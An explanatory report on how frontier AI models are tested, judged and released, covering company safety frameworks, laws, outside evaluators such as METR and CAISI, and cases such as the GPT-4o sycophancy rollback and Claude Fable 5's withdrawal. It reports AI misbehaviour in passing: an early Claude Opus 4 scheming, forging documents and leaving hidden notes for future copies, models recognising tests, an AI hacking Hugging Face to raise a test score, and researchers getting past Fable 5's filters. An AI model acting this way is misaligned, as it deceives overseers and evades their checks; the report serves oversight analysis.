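Some AI companies have written rules of this kind for their own models in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. These rules are easier to escape than NASA's would have been, because the same company builds and tests the model, judges whether it meets the rules, and can rewrite them.

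### From the first tests to the decision

To test whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, specialists ask it relevant questions and compare its answers with an expert's, or they give novices a harmless task of similar difficulty and check whether those using the model do better. The testers have to try hard, because a model that fails once may succeed later. If it solves a task 20% of the time, a user who can recognise a right answer has an 89% chance of getting one in ten attempts. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts.

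The company then compares the results with the thresholds in its framework. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new type of weapon. No test measures either ability directly, so somebody has to judge how far success in the tests would carry over to a real attempt.

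That judgement depends on who bears the burden of proof. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so that doubt counted against the model. By February 2026, this standard had become hard to apply to the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but wrote that ruling out the possibility required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, which is close to what crossing the threshold would have required.

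A model that reaches a threshold normally gets a conditional pass, meaning the company adds safeguards before releasing it. These include training the model to refuse certain requests and running separate AI filters that read each request and answer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development too.

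One advantage of such fixes is that the company can attack its own filters before anyone else does. But a filter that looks strong may still fail against a determined user. If it blocks 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Closing an account after a few suspicious requests would lower that chance considerably, so testers have to assess the filters and the monitoring together.

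Staff then put the evidence in writing. OpenAI says its staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. Google DeepMind's staff prepare a safety case, the kind of structured argument that BAE Systems drew up for the Nimrod. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a similar argument about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Claude, the family of models being assessed, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

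Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every model. It publishes a document called a system card with each release, and a model significantly more capable than those already analysed gets its own risk analysis. The fullest argument about a model's risks can therefore appear months after the public has started using it.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

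Executives make the final decision at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025) describes the role of its board. Google (2026) names the forum that approves model launches at Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind (2025) explains what must happen before the general release of a model with dangerous abilities.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Check on the decision |
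|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts write the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, and must approve it in one situation |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | OpenAI's leadership, which may reject the advice | A board committee oversees the decision and can delay a release |
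| Google DeepMind | Staff prepare a safety case | Launch Review forum | A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group without a financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. The executives need their approval only if "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose, plays a major part in the case for going ahead. The extra check is sensible because executives under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive. But they may also be too optimistic about their own safeguards, and the policy doesn't require anyone else's approval when they rely on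 those.

OpenAI's board committee can hold up a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns, but if the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead. Google DeepMind has the opposite default, and a model with a critical capability stays off general release until the governance body approves its safety case. How much this helps depends on who sits on that body and what they consider acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) says that its assessments now include an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the April 2026 version, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Part of the stated purpose of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is to enable "AI innovation and deployment", so the company's reviewers are supposed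 to help models get released as well as stop dangerous ones.

Staff who advise against a release at any of these companies are in much the same position as Boeing's certification engineers, because they work for the people who want to go ahead. Anthropic gives them some protection by letting them report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and promising not to retaliate. It also shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, which makes it more likely that someone will trace a false pass to the executives who approved it. All staff with regular clearance received this version until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information had become too sensitive to share with a growing workforce.

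### How the commitments to stop have changed

In December 2023, OpenAI's first framework limited releases to models whose risk the company rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. OpenAI replaced that rule in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it might now release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's announcement is narrower, saying that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Experts disagreed about the new framework, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

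Anthropic went further in February 2026, with version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It had previously committed to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, and not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version already allowed exceptions to this commitment. Anthropic could use interim measures while it prepared the required safeguards, and a footnote allowed it to lower those safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says there that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

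Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, but Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind.

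Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as an improvement based on more than two years of experience. In the policy, the company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

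The earlier example shows when this reasoning is right. In that example, a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false refusal, so refusal starts at a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model that would do 80% of the harm anyway, a false pass adds only 1.8 times the harm of a false refusal, and the threshold rises to about 36%.

Suppose that two companies each have a model with a 20% chance of being bad. Each should do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is releasing or holding back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses "prisoner's dilemma" for a situation in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. With these numbers the problem is easier than a prisoner's dilemma, because a credible assurance from each company would be enough to stop both.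 But if lost sales made a false refusal ten times as costly to each company, both would release whatever the other did, and they would need a binding rule. A clause that permits weaker safeguards after a rival's release makes assurances less credible, since each company knows that the other has left itself free to weaken its safeguards.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME magazine that Anthropic's change was understandable. He also worried that without fixed tripwires the danger could grow slowly, with no single moment that caused alarm. This resembles Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that Risk Reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the risk from the industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. The public would learn more than before, but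 the gatekeeper could record an unacceptable risk and still pass the model.

The commentator Mowshowitz disputes the strategy behind the change in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company at the front of the field can pull its rivals towards better practices. Mowshowitz replies that such a company also leads its rivals to race, and that the standard it sets is still "woefully inadequate". Both effects may be real, but neither writer measures which is larger.

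Anthropic has since met a threshold that might once have stopped it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had reached its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI itself improves. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself, according to the model's system card, dated 9 November. Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July, when it said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

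Under version 3, reaching this threshold doesn't require a pause unless one of the two situations applies. Reaching it mainly commits Anthropic to more work, such as logging and analysing all critical development activity and testing its safeguards harder. Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, as it made explicit in April, but an employee who wants to stop now has to justify the delay. Under the old rule, continuing without adequate safeguards meant breaking a promise, so the employee who wanted to continue had to justify it.

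### What the law requires of the decision

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused. A signatory must define in advance which risks it will accept. It then compares its test results with these limits, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty. According to METR (2025), a signatory goes ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only when it deems the risk acceptable.

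This is the closest the law comes to a duty to refuse, but the company sets the limits and makes the comparison. It must send its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, which doesn't approve models before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. An official who disagrees with a company's judgement must therefore argue against a model that may already have millions of users.

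California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. They must also publish a summary of the assessments with each new model. A company that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less in its framework.

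New York's legislature went further in June 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the law block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would remove the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its own commitment.

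### The record of release decisions

The table classifies the best-documented cases in which somebody had serious doubts about a model.

| Case | Outcome | Who forced it |
|---|---|---|
| Update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Pass, then a refusal three days after release | Users, by complaining |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Conditional pass: Anthropic released a corrected version | Anthropic, whose own tests agreed with an outside tester's |
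| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted release | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Delay of at least six weeks before training | Anthropic |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 (a separate step from the training delay) | Delay until filters against misuse improve | Anthropic |

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. A week later the company explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery to check this. It went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Complaints spread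 within days, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

Like Thiokol's engineers, the testers were uneasy but couldn't put numbers on their concern, and the measurements they did have looked good. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the trial results were favourable. OpenAI could easily reverse the mistake because it ran the model on its own computers.

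Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, advised against releasing an early version, even inside the company, because that version schemed and deceived so often. In Apollo's tests, the model tried to write self-spreading code, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though these attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Anthropic had seen related problems in its own tests and traced much of the behaviour to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions. It changed the training, concluded that it had largely solved the problem, and released a later version on 22 May 2025.

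Apollo could advise but not decide, so this hardly counts as a refusal. Anthropic didn't ignore the advice, since it did not release the version Apollo had tested. The case is closest to a conditional pass in which the candidate checks its own fix. Anthropic also gave the final model stronger filters and security because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold for helping novices make weapons. Here the burden of proof worked as intended, because uncertainty led to more protection.

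In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. No law or outside reviewer compelled this. The policy doesn't explain the decision either, because none of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version concerns hacking, and its changelog records no such threshold being removed since April. Executives can therefore act on a pressing danger even when their company's framework omits it. The restriction was temporary in effect, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June with added safeguards.

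A restricted release works unusually well against hacking, because defenders can use the head start to fix the flaws the model finds. It would do less against biological weapons, because a few months would not be enough time to vaccinate most people.

In the most recent case, Anthropic delayed its next generation of models before it began training them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 as one of several steps he described as voluntary. Anthropic had decided that these models required better alignment and security than it then had, so it moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if progress was too slow. Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing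 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported this pause, drawing on the essay.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but Anthropic was under pressure from critics, who can't veto a release but can make it more embarrassing to go ahead. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety had organised a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

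Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work, which is expensive. Nolan reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved and that more than 100 others would follow. If Anthropic carries this out, the moves will be better evidence of a real sacrifice than the date a training run starts.

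The company's shares rose by 15.9% that day, ABC News reports. The announcement may not have caused the whole rise, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. Still, a company that expects to lose its investors if it delays a model may be overestimating that risk.

OpenAI has delayed models too. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, noting that the weights could not be recalled after release. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. A year after that, an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test autonomously broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Unlike Anthropic's delay in November, this pause followed visible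 harm.

### Models that never reach a release decision

These cases can't be used to calculate a refusal rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many models they considered releasing. Releasing a bad model draws public criticism, and a company has reason to publicise a cautious decision that reflects well on it. It has less reason to announce that it trained a dangerous model and dropped it, since this would alarm the public and might tell rivals what it had learned. The known cases therefore probably include too many embarrassing releases and admired delays, and too few ordinary refusals.

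Even if companies disclosed everything, anyone calculating a refusal rate would have to decide what counts as a candidate. Suppose a company trains twelve versions of a model, rejects eleven after testing and releases the last. The refusal rate is 92% if each version is a candidate, but zero if only the finished product is. Most rejected versions will have been both less useful and less safe, and staff may never record which fault led to the rejection. Much of the selection happens before the formal review, just as some weak doctoral students leave before the viva.

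AI companies have begun to report some information about unreleased models. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover models that it uses internally if they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. California requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see these summaries. A model that a company drops before using it may be missing from both the Risk Reports and the summaries.

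## What outside reviewers of AI models can and do refuse

Apollo Research advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic could have released it anyway. Most outside reviewers of AI models can likewise test a model if its developer lets them, and warn the developer that it looks dangerous, but they can't keep it off the market. The US government did force a model off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls rather than a law on AI.

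### Who lets the reviewers in

The main government tester in the US is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. These evaluations have no refusal rate, because CAISI only assesses the models and the developer decides whether to release them.

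The public learns little about these tests. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them.

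CAISI may also be short of staff and money. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needs $84 million a year to carry out its work under the president's AI action plan. Since a developer can release its model unless someone persuades it not to, a fault that CAISI has no time to find will not delay the release.

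Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, works on similar terms. Developers give it access voluntarily and it publishes some of its findings, but it isn't a regulator and can't order a developer to delay a release.

Among private reviewers, METR has published the most about its access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, an internal team's criticism of it and sample data from its tests, and let METR interview key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm in writing a list of assumptions that METR's verdict would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list.

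Developers have also had a say in what METR publishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a developer's right to veto reviews makes a reviewer's published record harder to interpret. Suppose a reviewer assesses ten models and finds two unacceptably dangerous, and the developer blocks both reports. The public will see eight favourable reviews, which may all be accurate, and no refusals.

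METR had more freedom in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It carried out the assessment from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies chose which confidential evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

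Anthropic widened METR's access again in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR may disclose whether Anthropic has required redactions and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

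### The executive order of June 2026

The US government came close to giving itself a formal role in reviewing models. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a draft order that would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. AI companies objected that this would slow them down while their Chinese rivals faced nothing similar. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order could reduce America's advantage in AI.

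The order he signed on 2 June makes participation voluntary for developers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

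The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The government may therefore see a model well over a month before the public does, but 30 days is a maximum, and a developer can offer less. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify for this review.

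The agencies had until 1 August to write the detailed framework. They completed it that month, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see it. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) found the same on 13 October. Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute could therefore lose early access to American models under rules it may not be able to read.

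The government has a good reason to keep the test itself secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well on it, or badly. It is harder to see why it should hide the rest of the process, such as who sees the results and what happens if a model does alarmingly well. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the secrecy "baffling".

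The table compares the arrangements. None of them obliges the developer to follow the reviewer's advice.

| Reviewer | Who grants access | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, under its agreements | Developer | Before and after release | No provision for public reporting in the first agreements |
| US agencies, under the June order | Developer | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Neither the test nor the framework |
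| UK AI Security Institute | Developer | As agreed with the developer | Some findings |
| METR, pilot assessment | Four developers | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | METR's conclusions, and the confidential evidence that developers approved |
| METR, October 2026 review | Anthropic | After release | The whole review, though Anthropic could have vetoed it |
| METR, embedded team | Anthropic | Ongoing since October 2026 | METR's conclusions, and the evidence that Anthropic did not redact |

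### How Claude Fable 5 left the market and came back

Government and private teams tested Claude Fable 5 for weeks before Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to trusted organisations for defending their software. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

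Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models. The order, issued on 12 June, barred foreign nationals inside or outside the US from using them. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

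Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days off the market. It had been available for three days before that.

The government said it feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards and misuse the models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If that is right, the case shows how much legal power matters, because it took an order to get the model off the market after requests had failed.

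Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous. When it ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small and older ones, could write the one piece of attack code. If so, taking Fable 5 off the market would not have deprived attackers of anything. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

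The public evidence on the size of the danger favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The government has not published its analysis, and CAISI's opinion is known only from the company it was assessing. The order was also poorly suited to the problem, because even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a Canadian hospital would have lost access to the model while an American criminal kept it.

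But the government had to decide on 12 June, before anyone had finished those comparisons. It knew that outsiders had got past the safeguards within days of release, and it could not rule out that the same approach would unlock something worse. Anthropic ran the model on its own computers, so a suspension was easy to reverse. A pause of a few days to check Amazon's report would have been reasonable, but the case for 19 days is much weaker, unless the government knew something it hasn't disclosed.

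Anthropic admits that the new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If the company is right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, users lost some useful help for very little added safety.

The clash arose partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a breach of the safeguards had to be to warrant action. A source told Axios that an agreed way of rating such breaches might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic has since proposed such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a breach by how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. But Anthropic devised the scale after losing access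 to its own product, so it has an interest in one that would have cleared Fable 5.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help with testing. The export order may therefore have strengthened pre-release review more than the voluntary order signed ten days before it.

### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a different process. On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to give the model to a short list of trusted partners first. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity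 and one for science and technology policy.

OpenAI complied, then released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the preview gave the government time to assess the model's capabilities. Two days before the public release, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because approving individual customers for a preview is different from approving the public release. But people outside the process can't tell from them whether the government could have stopped GPT-5.6. OpenAI had just seen export controls take a rival's best product off the market, so it had good reason to treat the government's request as an order. Conner calls the system de facto licensing, and Axios wrote that both companies' models got "nods from the government".

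A licence, however, would normally come with a written decision. If the government had formally refused GPT-5.6, OpenAI could have asked for its reasons and challenged them in court. If it had formally approved the model and the model then caused a disaster, voters could have blamed the government. The White House did neither, so it kept its influence over the release and avoided responsibility for the result. TechCrunch ran an article headlined *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (CSET, 2026), and there is still no public answer.

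Altman called the process "very productive" and said that OpenAI would learn from it for next time. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained of far too much confusion about the White House's vetting. They may both be right, since only Altman took part in the process.

An informal system can also treat companies unequally without anyone noticing. Before the Fable 5 order, the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. There is no evidence that this influenced the order, and Amazon's report gave the government a separate reason to act. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the government can show whether the government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI.

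### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's risk reports

METR has no power over releases, but it has put its opinions in writing, so readers can follow how they changed over a year. In the table, sabotage means harmful actions that a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe.

| Published | Danger and models | METR's view of the risk | METR's view of Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|---|
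| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | Supports the conclusion, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Several of the supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or less capable models | Very low | Does not adequately support the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models up to July 2026 | Probably low | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
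| November 2026 | Automated research by models up to July 2026 | Low | The models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |

METR agreed in every review that the risk was low, but it became much less satisfied with Anthropic's arguments. In October 2025 it accepted most of them. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's main objection was that the model might reason in a misaligned way "instinctually", without writing anything down for the testers to read. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and the number of significant issues fell from six to three. METR defines a significant issue as one that creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not undermine the report's main conclusion. It rated no issue "critical", its stronger label for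 issues likely to affect that conclusion.

In March 2026, METR (2026) suspected that Opus 4.6 could sometimes tell when Anthropic was testing it, which would make its good behaviour in the tests less reassuring. METR also found mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It still judged the risk very low, but said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

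No reviewer can have that kind of evidence before a release. METR's review of Opus 4 likewise appeared five months after the model became public. These verdicts therefore don't show what METR would have concluded if Anthropic had asked it beforehand whether to go ahead.

METR (2026) gave the harshest verdict in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model taking over research and development in any field. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices, and to Anthropic counting one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research but cannot yet do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion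 on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

Anthropic planned to revise the public report in response, and METR reviewed the expected changes. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the model was safe enough, and neither version of the review called for Anthropic to withdraw it.

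METR was right to separate the two questions, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But a PhD examiner who found that a thesis didn't support its conclusion would normally at least ask for corrections, even if she had other reasons to believe the conclusion. If the burden of proof is on the developer, an inadequate safety argument should likewise count against the release, whatever else the reviewer knows. Anthropic's reports have not had to meet that standard, because nothing depended on METR's verdict.

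By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

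A verdict that relies on the models' limits will stop being valid as the models improve. METR's next review, in November, suggests this could happen soon. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its AI research threshold.

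METR's embedded team had seen far more for this review than Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from Anthropic's internal report. But the public benefited less from that access than it might have. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, since speeding up Anthropic's rivals would make the danger worse, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed what it could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

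### Whether powerless evaluators lend cover to releases

Some critics think this kind of review does more harm than good. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to decline the audit. To Gyges, calling such an arrangement a check on the company looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

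Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. That deals with one obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators with friends at the company may still find it hard to criticise them.

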